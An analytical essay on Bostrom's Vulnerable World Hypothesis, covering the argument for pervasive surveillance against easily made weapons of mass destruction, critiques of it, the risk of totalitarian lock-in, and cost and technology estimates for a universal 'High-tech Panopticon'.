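# Pervasive Monitoring to Restrict Dangerous Capabilities, and the Risk of Lock-In

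## The problem that pervasive monitoring is meant to solve

Pervasive monitoring is the continuous observation of all or nearly all people, whether or not anyone suspects them of anything. Public debates about surveillance mostly weigh privacy against preventing crime and small-scale terrorism. A smaller literature, in philosophy and the study of global risk, concerns the possibility that technology could one day give individuals or small groups a dangerous capability, meaning the practical ability to cause mass death or destruction. Some of its writers argue that a society might then survive only by watching everyone closely enough to stop an attack before it happened. Such monitoring could also help a tyranny last, perhaps permanently.

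The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the first of these dangers at length in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Others had discussed the idea before, but the physicist Michael Nielsen writes in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that he knows of no earlier in-depth analysis. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and gray ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

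### Easy nukes

An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are difficult and expensive to produce. Nobody knew this in September 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction after reading that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of useful energy from the atom as "moonshine". Bostrom asks what would have happened if sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass had been enough to set off a nuclear explosion. Anyone with glass, metal and a battery could then have destroyed a city.

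Szilard would try secrecy first, as he did in real life, but few of his colleagues would stop publishing without a reason, and explaining the reason would spread the secret. Suppose he and Einstein then persuade President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside guarded government laboratories. The government could hardly defend the ban in public without revealing its purpose. The students and lecturers it forced out would speculate about the reason, and some would guess right. One might tell a friend to impress him, and another might publish because she thought the ban was wrong.

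A secret is harder to keep when more people know it. If each of *n* people has an independent chance *p* of releasing it, the chance that at least one will is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 500 people and a 1 per cent chance for each, this exceeds 99 per cent. Even if the United States kept a secret perfectly, scientists abroad could still discover the same thing.

A ban on materials fails because the materials are everywhere, and no civilization can give up metal. A government could stop the manufacture of glass and confiscate window panes, but shards would remain for a long time, and some people would hide their batteries and magnets before the police arrived. The political will for such measures would probably appear only after several cities had been destroyed.

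The remaining option is punishment, which in Bostrom's story goes as far as execution on the spot for possessing the wrong things. Most people don't need this threat, because hardly anyone wants to destroy a city. But it would not deter those who do want to and accept that they will die, even if they were certain to be caught. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for these few actors, who would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it.

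In the hopeful scenario, people abandon the cities and live without glass or electricity, under constant police raids and networks of paid informants. In the worse one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb from what remains. The knowledge of how to build one survives, and the danger returns as soon as somebody relearns how to make sheet glass.

On Nielsen's account, much of the real world's safety rests on the difference between this story and actual physics. The obstacle to making nuclear weapons is the material, since nobody knows an easy way to make plutonium and governments control what exists. Energy is a minor expense by comparison. At a wholesale price of about five cents per kilowatt-hour, the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost about $50,000, while the Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. Even a well-informed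 person can fail to predict whether a technology will work. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, the American chief of staff and a former teacher of physics and chemistry, was sure that the atomic bomb would never go off.

### How large is the apocalyptic residual?

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would be willing to cause mass destruction. In a world of eight billion people, that is more than 8,000. They would not need to coordinate, because if a few hundred of them each destroyed one city, the combined damage would be enough to devastate civilization. Their motives could include ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion, or curiosity about what would happen.

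The figure is a judgement based on the fact that such people have existed. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and the terrorist network Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and anonymous hackers have shut down city services for ransom. Bostrom concedes that the hackers are weak evidence, because far more people are willing to extort money from a city than to destroy it.

Bostrom expects little from shrinking the residual, and suggests that halving it might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. This is because he is unsure whether devastating civilization with the technology would take one willing person, a hundred, or ten thousand, and he treats each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely. We can reconstruct his figures by noting that halving the number of willing people lowers it by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the possible thresholds span three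 orders of magnitude, the chance of devastation falls by 0.3/3, or ten percentage points. If they span six, it falls by five.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković is more hopeful in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply to Bostrom. He argues that the residual is not a fixed list of people, and that it is more useful to study which experiences bring someone into it. He suggests totalitarianism, which he thinks radicalizes both its followers and its victims. The effect is named after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* whose persecution during China's Cultural Revolution turns her against humanity as a whole. A novel cannot establish how often this happens, and Ćirković calls for further research. Reducing the number of recruits could make a real difference if an attack needs many participants, but if one person is enough, the residual would have to be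 zero.

### The hypothesis and its threshold

Bostrom generalizes from the story to what he calls the vulnerable world hypothesis. If technological development continues, it states, humanity will at some point attain a set of capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world moves far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition, which is roughly the world as it now is, has three features:

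1. States have limited capacity for preventive policing, which means stopping a forbidden act before anyone carries it out. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make illegal acts virtually impossible, even acts that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly disfavours.
2. The world has limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism exists for solving coordination problems among states, particularly where their vital security interests are involved.
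3. Motives are diverse. Many people and states act to a substantial degree from self-interest, and a few actors belong to the apocalyptic residual.

The word "semi-anarchic" describes conditions within countries as well as the absence of a world government. Murders still happen in well-run states that outlaw them, so even these states are partly anarchic.

"Devastation" also has a set meaning. It is anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people (about 1.2 billion today) or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent is more than double the share of the world's population killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. The Great Depression probably cut world output by no more than 15 per cent, and the world economy regained most of that loss before the decade was over.

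Most of humanity could survive an event that met this threshold. Bostrom chose it because he is asking whether the harm would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic countermeasures, and he thinks harm short of extinction could be. He also mentions a stricter version, in which the default outcome is extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, but evidence for the ordinary version does not establish the stricter one.

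The hypothesis is conditional, so it could be true without civilization being doomed. Bostrom regards its truth as "an open question", but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Asked in Gulan Media's *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan* (2026) whether the world is already vulnerable in this sense, he replied that AI and biotechnology are "still at least a little bit off" from that stage.

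Nielsen observes that the vulnerable world hypothesis can't be tested in the usual way, because it covers all possible future technologies and nobody can search them all. People can only judge how plausible it is from what they know about fire, pandemics and nuclear weapons. Nielsen calls a rough converse the "Friendly World Hypothesis". It holds that capabilities which make the end of civilization nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely to appear, even if policing and governance stay as they are. It is not a strict negation, because a world with no technology that ends civilization would be friendly in Nielsen's sense but could still be vulnerable in Bostrom's if it had one that kills a billion people.

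Ćirković finds the opening condition, that "technological development continues", ambiguous, because development could continue in many directions and people can influence which. The urn makes invention look like blind luck, but he thinks researchers could map the space of possible technologies and avoid drawing the black balls. Bostrom partly agrees. He suggests imagining that the balls have different textures, which give some clue to their colour, and he favours slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. They disagree about how far such foresight could go, and no one has yet mapped the possible technologies well enough to settle the question.

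### Four types of vulnerability

Individuals with terrible intentions are only one way in which technology could devastate civilization. Bostrom distinguishes four types:

- Type-0 ("surprising strangelets"): a technology carries a hidden danger, and people who use it after ordinary scrutiny devastate civilization by accident, as in an imagined physics experiment that converts the Earth into a strange form of matter.
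- Type-1 ("easy nukes"): a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that actors in the apocalyptic residual are extremely likely to cause devastation.
- Type-2a ("safe first strike"): a few powerful actors, usually states, are able to devastate civilization and have incentives to do it, for instance because whoever attacks first survives.
- Type-2b ("worse global warming"): a great many actors each have an incentive to do slight damage, and the sum of the damage is devastating.

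The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to use and still create a Type-1 vulnerability. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, and the world might not count as vulnerable. The world would count as vulnerable if the same five people could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release.

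Surveillance of individuals is mainly relevant to Type-1 vulnerabilities. If a sufficiently destructive weapon is easy to make, missing even one person could be catastrophic, and punishment afterwards would come too late. Type-0 accidents involve no intent to harm, so surveillance would find no plot. The first-strike danger comes from governments, which would themselves run the surveillance. Bostrom thinks stronger domestic control might reduce this danger, for example by making arms treaties easier to verify, but could equally increase it, because the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were good at taxation, conscription and propaganda. Emissions build up slowly, so authorities can penalize polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. Bostrom does allow for Type-2b cases in which close monitoring would matter, such as a new technology that let criminal organizations grow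 without limit.

### Deterrence, chokepoints and lock-in

Deterrence and prevention both aim to reduce attacks, but only deterrence depends on what people expect. A factory owner, for example, may decide to obey the law because they expect a fine for illegal emissions. To prevent an attack in the easy-nukes world, the police would have to reach the room before somebody connected the battery.

Pervasive monitoring also differs from chokepoint monitoring, which tracks the few materials, machines or facilities that a dangerous activity needs. Real nuclear weapons require plutonium or enriched uranium, which inspectors can track without monitoring the general population. Biology may have chokepoints too. Bostrom suggests that governments could restrict DNA synthesis to a small number of closely monitored providers instead of letting anybody buy a synthesis machine. A weapon made from glass, metal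 and batteries would have no chokepoint. For that situation, he imagines requiring everyone to wear a "freedom tag", a device with a camera and microphone.

The last distinction, between entrenchment and lock-in, concerns how long a bad government might survive. Entrenchment makes a government harder to remove, though not necessarily for ever. Bostrom acknowledges that a despot could use better surveillance to protect himself from rebellion. This would entrench his rule, but he might still lose a war or die without a capable successor. Lock-in is a state that, once reached, is very unlikely to be reversed over an extremely long time. Bostrom describes something like this when he imagines a pernicious ideology capturing a world government, which might then never permit the experiments that could reveal a better system. He writes that this "could be game over for political progress". A dictatorship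 that kept power for forty years with the help of cameras and then fell would have been entrenched but not locked in.

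## The argument for watching everyone

Bostrom reaches pervasive monitoring by elimination. He goes through the other ways of preventing a catastrophe like the one in the easy-nukes story, argues that each would fail in some cases, and is left with surveillance. He doesn't number his steps, but they amount to five premises and a conclusion:

1. If technological development continues, somebody may discover an easy way to cause mass destruction.
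2. Some people would use it.
3. Governments cannot deter or convert all of those people.
4. Governments cannot always keep the knowledge and the materials from them.
5. Only preventive policing based on surveillance gives general protection against them.
6. There is therefore a reason to build such policing, and the reason is as strong as the vulnerable world hypothesis is probable.

Most of the premises are modest claims, qualified with "may", "some" or "not always", so showing that another measure would often work does not refute them. The claim that *only* surveillance gives general protection is much stronger, and most of the serious disagreement is about it.

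### Whether the technology would arrive

Even if very few inventions could destroy civilization, people will probably make one if they keep inventing for long enough. Optimists can argue that such inventions must be very rare, because people have made an enormous number of inventions and civilization has survived them all. Suppose people have made a billion inventions, each with the same small risk of destroying civilization. If that risk were about 0.7 in a billion, humanity would have had an even chance of getting this far, and the next billion inventions would again carry an even chance of disaster.

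A related argument is that if a catastrophic process were easy to start, it would have started by chance already. Nielsen finds this partly reasonable, but thinks it fails to account for deliberate search. Water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that billions of years of random mixing have produced hardly any of them. If one arrangement were dangerous, somebody who understood water well enough could find it directly.

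Nielsen also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each sealed in a thin layer of oxide. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would never have seen one. But burning magnesium is hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and release more oxygen, so a chemist with a little oxygen and an intense spark might set the whole surface alight. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example helps show how a world could be vulnerable without anybody suspecting it.

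If such technologies are possible, people might still avoid inventing them. Bostrom calls general relinquishment "exceedingly unpromising", because it would mean stopping invention almost everywhere, and permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. Ćirković compares this to despairing of car repair because a car has tens of thousands of parts. A good mechanic has a mental map of what each group of parts does and which ones tend to fail, without knowing every part in detail. Ćirković wants a similar map of technologies, which would work because every technology develops out of neighbouring ones by steps that somebody can explain. Forecasters already combine expert surveys, patent analysis and simulation for single industries such as aerospace.

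Attackers might also read the map, and Bostrom notes that risk assessment can increase risk by producing information that helps them. Nielsen says that the nuclear weapons designer Ted Taylor told an interviewer he knew a very simple way to make a crude bomb, but refused to describe it. The physicist Peter Zimmerman read the interview and carried out the design. That hint was enough for an expert, and a map with the black balls marked on it would reveal much more.

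Steering also has to work on people who don't want to be steered. Bostrom would discourage research on laser isotope separation, which could make it cheaper to enrich uranium. Critics of such bans reply that power companies would obey them but governments seeking weapons would not, so a ban might mostly stop peaceful uses. Money is another obstacle. Nielsen points out that safety is often a public good, which markets undersupply, and suggests taxing technologies for the harm they do to others. He regards the general problem of how to make protective technology profitable in a free society as unsolved.

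Bostrom claims only a limited benefit for steering. Delaying a dangerous technology by a month could matter if every month without a defence carries a significant risk, but the delay does not help much if the defence is far harder to develop than the weapon. Steering could lower the probability of a black ball, perhaps by a lot, but nobody can yet say that it would bring that probability near zero.

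### Whether anyone would use it

Few people want mass death. Most terrorists want something else, such as a policy change or control of territory, and a government can sometimes negotiate with them. People who want destruction for its own sake are rarer, and they may also be less competent and have fewer allies. Almost nobody does the terrible things that already seem possible.

This may be because such attacks are harder than they look, because the people who want to carry them out are bad at it, or because the police are stopping them. If difficulty or incompetence has protected us, an easy weapon would remove that protection. If the police have protected us, existing police methods deserve more credit than Bostrom gives them, although some of those methods are forms of surveillance.

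Bostrom replies that any randomly chosen person has some small chance of being motivated to cause this kind of destruction, so in a population of billions somebody almost certainly would be. He adds that the idea would become much more prominent everywhere after the first attack. This is plausible, but we can't infer from it how large the chance is.

### Deterring or converting the attackers

Since punishment cannot deter the apocalyptic residual, the alternative is to change what its members want. Bostrom estimates that halving their number would bring little benefit, and we can check this against his own example of a technology with which an average person could easily kill at least a million people. He suggests that the number the person could kill is then about equally likely to be one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion, or everyone.

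Devastation in his sense takes about 1.2 billion deaths. If 8,000 people are willing to attack, and all of them succeed, we can work out how far their number would have to fall:

| Deaths per attacker | Attackers needed for devastation | Most willing people the world could tolerate | Reduction required from 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,200 | 1,199 | 85% |
| 10 million | 120 | 119 | 98.5% |
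| 100 million | 12 | 11 | 99.9% |
| 1 billion | 2 | 1 | 99.99% |
| Everyone | 1 | 0 | 100% |

Cutting the number of willing people from 8,000 to 4,000 would not prevent devastation in any of these cases. Halving the number prevents devastation only if the original number is between the number needed to cause it and twice that number. Bostrom's 5 or 10 per cent is roughly the probability that it falls in that range.

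The estimate has two weaknesses. It treats each order of magnitude as equally likely because the true likelihoods are unknown, and evidence that real weapons would need many attackers would make a halving more valuable. It also measures only whether civilization crosses the threshold. In the top row of the table, 4,000 fewer attackers could mean four billion fewer deaths, even though both outcomes count as devastation.

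Ćirković worries about what he calls a vicious circle: governments that gradually strengthen surveillance and policing could drift towards totalitarianism, which would radicalize more people and enlarge the residual that the surveillance was meant to contain. On Bostrom's assumptions, though, doubling the residual should raise the risk about as little as halving it would lower it. The circle would therefore be most dangerous if surveillance multiplied the residual many times over, or if an attack needed a large number of people. Ćirković suspects that even Type-1 weapons are likely to require some minimum number of coordinated attackers, which would make both his worry and his proposed remedy, deradicalization, more important than Bostrom's estimate implies.

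Bostrom allows that changing or screening people's motives could help a great deal for a time. At first, only specialists in a certain kind of laboratory might be able to use a new biological technique. Closer screening of job applicants could then keep it from a would-be attacker for a few years and give governments time to prepare for when anybody could use it.

### Withholding knowledge and materials

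In the United States, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets defence agencies block a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. Bostrom observes that the act doesn't bind an inventor who never applies for a patent. American agencies also tried and failed to stop the publication and use of strong encryption in the 1970s and 1980s. When scientists later debated whether to censor some avian flu research, the controversy may have drawn more attention to the results than publication would have. Even if a few journal editors agreed to reject dangerous papers, an author could post the work online.

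Bostrom concedes that these examples may make secrecy look less effective than it is, because the public never hears about successfully kept secrets.

The premise is only that governments cannot *always* withhold what an attacker needs, so one dangerous recipe with common ingredients would be enough to make it true. Nuclear weapons are the best evidence that governments can withhold it. When Bostrom was writing, more than seventy years after Hiroshima, only nine states had them and nobody believed that a terrorist group ever had. He gives part of the credit to treaties and other nonproliferation efforts, but those efforts depend on a key material being scarce.

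### Whether only surveillance gives general protection

Bostrom says that a vulnerability closes once people can reasonably afford a technology that keeps the attacks from doing unacceptable damage. Against an engineered disease, cheap vaccines, better masks or stronger immune systems might do as much as surveillance. The danger of a technology depends partly on what else exists alongside it. Nielsen makes a similar point about fire, which is much easier to deal with in a place that has fire-retardant materials, firefighters and suitable laws.

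Some defenders of open technological progress go further and suppose that every dangerous technology has an antidote. They conclude that people should invent as widely and as fast as possible so that the antidotes arrive in time. We can test the value of inventing widely with the urn. Suppose it holds 100 balls, including one black ball and its antidote, and drawing the black ball before the antidote is fatal. One person drawing one ball at a time has a 50 per cent chance of survival. If ten people draw at once, there is a 1 in 11 chance that both balls come out in the same round, which is survivable, so the chance of survival rises only slightly, to about 55 per cent.

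Faster invention helps more if a black ball takes time to do its damage. If the remedy comes ten inventions after the danger, doubling the pace of invention halves the wait.

An invention protects nobody until people manufacture and distribute it. An attacker may need to release a pathogen only once, in one place, while a vaccine would have to reach billions of people. Faster research does little to shorten the time this takes unless production speeds up too. Some dangers may also have no antidote. Bostrom thinks this may be true of nuclear weapons, in which case an easy way to make them would leave the world permanently vulnerable unless the technology were lost.

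The case for political liberty builds on the case for defences. On this view, free societies are good at producing protective technology because many people can pursue different ideas at once, and one person's mistake does not bind everyone else. A state that watched everyone might lose this advantage. Bostrom himself says that people who believe everything they do is on the record might become more guarded and conventional, which would be unlikely to encourage invention. The state might also suppress harmless research, since new industries can produce rivals for power.

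Bostrom argues that surveillance could also benefit invention, since it would be safe to continue scientific and technological development even in a vulnerable world if surveillance and global governance protected it from most vulnerabilities. Nobody has observed a fully monitored society long enough to know how inventive it would be. The liberty argument gives a reason to expect fewer defences under surveillance, but it does not show that a free society would find the right defence before somebody used the weapon.

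Surveillance also has gaps. Bostrom claims that a state making full use of current technology could plausibly deal with "a considerable chunk" of Type-1 vulnerabilities. Success would depend on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether they look different from innocent activity.

The system would also need to cover every country. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, one state that refused to monitor its citizens would put all the others in danger, even if it refused because its constitution protects privacy. Bostrom compares such a state, however well run, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. He therefore pairs surveillance with global governance strong enough to overrule a state that refuses. A country that built the system alone would give up just as much privacy and remain exposed to attackers elsewhere.

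The fifth premise is therefore more convincing in a weaker form: if surveillance worked, it would cover more kinds of attack than any other single measure. Bostrom mostly considers the alternatives one at a time and finds that each leaves gaps, but this doesn't settle how much protection several would give together. For example, laboratory screening could delay a biological attack, while vaccines and air filters reduced the damage from one that got through. He thinks such combinations would still protect only against special subsets of cases. That is probably right for a weapon made from glass, metal and batteries, but less obviously so for the biological weapons he considers a more realistic danger.

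### How strong the reason is

Bostrom describes his conclusion as a "pro tanto" reason, meaning one that other reasons can outweigh. He says its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. A small probability therefore gives only a weak reason, which does not by itself oblige anyone to build anything.

His formula covers surveillance and global governance together. It overstates the case for surveillance alone, since the hypothesis could be true because of dangers that monitoring individuals would do little about, such as nuclear first strikes. The most important probability is that of a Type-1 vulnerability that surveillance could guard against but less drastic measures could not.

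The reason also supports only the power to suppress, with extreme reliability, acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. It doesn't support monitoring people for dissent, but it also doesn't require the power to be legitimate. Bostrom says that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would in theory be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a scheme on the rest of the world in an emergency.

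Nielsen takes the vulnerable world hypothesis seriously but doubts that the benefits of such a regime would outweigh its harms. He suspects that there are other solutions, though he has not settled on one. He also asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect and suppress catastrophic threats while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as those people have now. By "provable" he means very strong guarantees, since mathematics alone cannot prove how an institution will behave.

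Part of Nielsen's hope comes from experience with technology companies. Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about the typical citizen, and he is surprised by how little harm companies like it seem to have done. This is his impression, not a count of abuses, and he does not offer the companies as a model. He also finds it encouraging that most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight, because this means designers have not yet tried some obvious improvements.

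In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that liberal democracies may have to accept more surveillance to prevent a few people from harming millions. They consider human moral psychology, which evolved in small groups, badly suited to a world where such harm is possible. Their main proposal is moral enhancement, which means improving people's moral dispositions, possibly by biomedical means.

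Bostrom doubts that anything short of re-engineering human nature worldwide could change motives enough to eliminate the apocalyptic residual. But he allows, citing Persson and Savulescu, that making people slightly more benevolent could help indirectly, by making them more cooperative and more willing to support stronger governance. Their book came out seven years before his paper, and their argument doesn't depend on the vulnerable world hypothesis.

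### Whether Bostrom recommends it

Bostrom writes that the paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments for and against. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks, partly because they are already well known, and warns readers not to infer that he thinks they are minor.

He gave much the same account to Oxford's student newspaper after a TED talk in Vancouver. In Cherwell's *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, he said that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He explained that it observes that a general ability to protect civilization from black balls would require extremely effective preventive policing, supported by mass surveillance, along with ways to resolve the worst global coordination problems. He also acknowledged "huge downsides and indeed massive risks".

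Critics answer that the public presentation went further than the argument. He published in a policy journal, and his talk and interviews gave the surveillance system more prominence than a passing thought experiment would have had. Cherwell's headline, printed above his own denial, is a fair example of what people took away. Ćirković defends him against some of this criticism. Ćirković reads the paper as saying that its measures would increase the potential for totalitarianism only in proportion to the threat, and that something like the surveillance system would be necessary only if humanity were unlucky in the technologies it discovered.

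The critics do have some support in the text. In the opening list of policy implications, Bostrom writes that civilization "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" to have a general capacity to deal with easy weapons of mass destruction. He also writes that a net increase in the risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting. He closes by telling anyone who can influence policing or global governance to consider that fundamental changes in those areas may be the only general solution. These statements are all conditional or tentative, so it is wrong to report that he advocates watching everyone. But he was advising people with power, and a reader who missed the conditions could easily think he was recommending it.

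## Tagging and watching every person: the proposed system and today's technology

If only surveillance gives general protection against weapons of mass destruction that are easy to make, that protection requires a system that can watch everyone. Bostrom sketches one in a vignette called "High-tech Panopticon". The name comes from a prison that the philosopher Jeremy Bentham proposed in 1785, in which jailers in a central tower could look into any of the surrounding cells without the prisoners seeing them. Bostrom says the details are only for illustration, but they are specific enough to estimate the system's cost and to compare it with what police forces and companies use in 2026.

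### How the High-tech Panopticon would work

In the system Bostrom describes, everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with microphones and cameras pointing in several directions. He describes the tag as only slightly more advanced than devices people already wear or carry, such as mobile phones, police body cameras, the wristbands some parents use to track their children, and the ankle tags several countries use as an alternative to prison. He gave it an Orwellian name to remind readers of the full range of ways a state might use it. Glasses could do the same job, and manufacturers could add features that benefit the wearer.

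The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. Software classifies the wearer's activity, hand movements and nearby objects in real time. Encryption protects the recording from outsiders during upload, but in any ordinary design the system's own computers must decrypt it to analyse it.

When the software detects something suspicious, it sends the recording to a "patriot monitoring station", a vast office complex staffed day and night, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can speak to the wearer through the tag, ask what they are doing, or tell them to turn to give the cameras a better view. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the officer can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Bostrom expects only a small fraction of people to continue after repeated warnings, and they would face arrest or some other penalty.

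Repeated warnings make sense while someone spends days preparing an attack, but not once they are holding the battery. The software would therefore have to recognize the attack early, when the preparations look most like ordinary activity.

People may take the tag off only in places that have adequate sensors of their own, which in the vignette include most indoor environments and motor vehicles. They could remove it at home, but only because the home would already contain cameras and microphones. Bostrom does not say what would happen if a tag stopped transmitting somewhere else. The system would presumably have to treat a lost signal as suspicious, so every flat battery or broken strap would trigger an alert.

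The vignette includes some privacy protections. Software blurs intimate parts of the body, and it can hide faces and name tags until they are needed for an investigation. Other software and human supervisors watch everything the freedom officers do. Blurring and hiding limit what an officer sees, but the system must still store the original recording to be able to reveal a face later.

In a footnote, Bostrom suggests that the public could do some of the reviewing. The system would send an anonymous version of a suspicious recording to 100 random citizens, and if at least ten of them thought it needed investigating, the authorities would get the full version. Each alert needs 100 viewers, so with one alert per person per month, the average citizen would have to watch 100 recordings a month, or more than three a day. A recording of somebody making a weapon out of household materials would also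 show 100 strangers how to do it. That would matter if the recipe were still secret, but less if it were already public, as it is in the case Bostrom has in mind.

A narrower version would require tags only for people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern". It would be much cheaper and would leave most people alone, but it would miss any attacker who was not on the list.

### What it would cost

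Bostrom writes that if the price fell to around $140 a person a year, the whole world could have continuous monitoring for less than 1 per cent of world output. The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the world's population at 8.2 billion in July 2026, so the bill would come to about $1.15 trillion a year. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) gives two figures for world output. One converts national figures at market exchange rates. The other uses purchasing-power parity, which allows for the fact that the same money buys more in poorer countries. With 7.7 billion people in 2019, the comparison is as follows:

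| Year and measure | World output | Cost at $140 a person | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, market exchange rates | $88.5 trillion | $1.08 trillion | 1.2% |
| 2019, purchasing-power parity | $140.6 trillion | $1.08 trillion | 0.8% |
| 2026, market exchange rates | $126.3 trillion | $1.15 trillion | 0.9% |
| 2026, purchasing-power parity | $222.8 trillion | $1.15 trillion | 0.5% |

So the claim is correct today on both measures, but when Bostrom published it in 2019, it was correct only at purchasing-power parity. Using the United Nations projection of 8.3 billion people, given in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), changes the 2026 shares by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. Market exchange rates are better for estimating the cost of goods bought on world markets, such as chips, while purchasing-power parity is better for local officers' wages.

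It is harder to tell whether anyone could run the system for $140 a person. Bostrom gives no breakdown of that figure. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) roughly estimates the cost of one part of the work, having an AI model examine the images. He assumes that the United States has 100 million surveillance cameras and that a model examines one frame from each camera every ten seconds. He also assumes that each frame takes 1,000 tokens, the units in which AI companies measure and price their models' work, and that a million tokens cost ten cents. The total is about $30 billion a year.

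That works out at roughly $315 a camera, more than twice Bostrom's per-person budget for the whole system. Ten seconds between frames is also long enough to miss an important action, such as someone connecting a battery. Examining one frame a second would cost about $3,150 a person, or a fifth of world output at market exchange rates if everyone were monitored.

These prices may fall. Patel says that a given level of AI capability becomes ten times cheaper every year. If that continued, analyzing one frame a second would cost about $32 a person in 2028. This estimate extends a rule of thumb over two years, but even a much slower decline would make the price of analysis a weak long-term objection to the system.

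Other costs would probably fall more slowly. Video at one megabit a second, which is modest quality, comes to about 3,900 gigabytes per person per year. If the whole $140 went on sending and storing it, that would allow less than four cents per gigabyte. Designers could avoid most of this cost by analysing the video on the tag and uploading only the unusual parts, though officers would then have less to look at if the tag's software missed something.

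The device itself might be affordable. 404 Media's *Larry Ellison’s AI-Powered Surveillance Dystopia Is Already Here* quotes Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, as saying his company's body cameras cost $70 and guessing that a normal one costs $7,000. A $70 camera that lasted two years would use a quarter of the budget. But this is Ellison's claim about his own company's product, and a police camera does not have to run all day and night.

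Bostrom adds that at $140 the system would plausibly save money even if nobody ever tried to destroy civilization. If it nearly eliminated many forms of crime, governments could spend less on police, courts and prisons, and people who trusted each other more might do more business. The system would save money only if these savings and gains exceeded $1.15 trillion a year. Studies of ordinary cameras are limited evidence of whether they would, because criminals can avoid those cameras by going somewhere else, which would be much harder under universal surveillance.

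### Brin's open cameras and Stross's separate devices

In Bostrom's vignette, the officers and the people who oversee them are part of the same system. The science-fiction writer David Brin had already proposed a different arrangement in *The Transparent Society* (1998). He imagines two cities with cameras throughout their streets. In one, the pictures go only to the police. In the other, any citizen can look through any camera, including some inside police headquarters. Brin thinks the cameras are coming in any case, so people should insist on being able to watch the authorities too.

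Mutual transparency would give outsiders evidence an internal supervisor might prefer to hide. Officers would still have more power than the citizens watching them, because officers can make arrests. Open cameras would also help attackers, who could check where the police were and copy techniques from other people's recordings. A government using Brin's idea against easily made weapons would have to close the most dangerous recordings to the public, and citizens could not then check how officers treated the people in them.

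Charles Stross, also a science-fiction writer, expected a police state to grow out of many separate devices that nobody had planned as one system. His *The Panopticon Singularity* (2002) lists ten technologies with estimates of when they would be ready. Smart cameras were already available. Software that recognizes people by their walk would take up to five years, radar that detects weapons through clothing two to eight, and a system that locates objects from reflected mobile-phone signals three to ten. The list also includes tiny radio tags, portable chemical analysers, computers that enforce copyright, and data mining across public and private records.

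Stross's main argument is that earlier police states needed more secret policemen to watch more people and eventually ran short of workers, whereas a state can extend automated surveillance by adding machines. By tapping the largest internet providers, it could also read nearly everyone's email without touching anyone's computer.

Some of his devices, such as radio tags that the police scatter like dust, have not become ordinary police tools. The general pattern has held up better. Bostrom also thinks a society could drift into full surveillance without any great shock. Each step would be convenient or profitable for somebody, and eventually only "one more turn of the screw" would separate the society from the Panopticon. The state of the component technologies is therefore a better guide to how close the world is to such a system than the absence of anything like a freedom tag.

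### Recognizing faces

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs one of the leading tests of face recognition. In its identification test, software compares one face with a gallery of millions. The software can miss a person who is in the gallery or match somebody who isn't. A developer can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, so NIST fixes the false-match rate at three in 1,000 searches and then compares miss rates, as explained in Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1:N*.

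In the March 2025 round, the best software had an error rate of 0.07 per cent, or seven mistakes in 10,000 searches, with a gallery of 12 million police mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*. The French company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) says that it took first place in all the mugshot categories in August 2026 and made over 40 per cent fewer errors with visa and border photographs than in its 2025 entry. The announcement is the company's own and gives no absolute error rates, so it shows that the software is still improving but not how accurate it now is.

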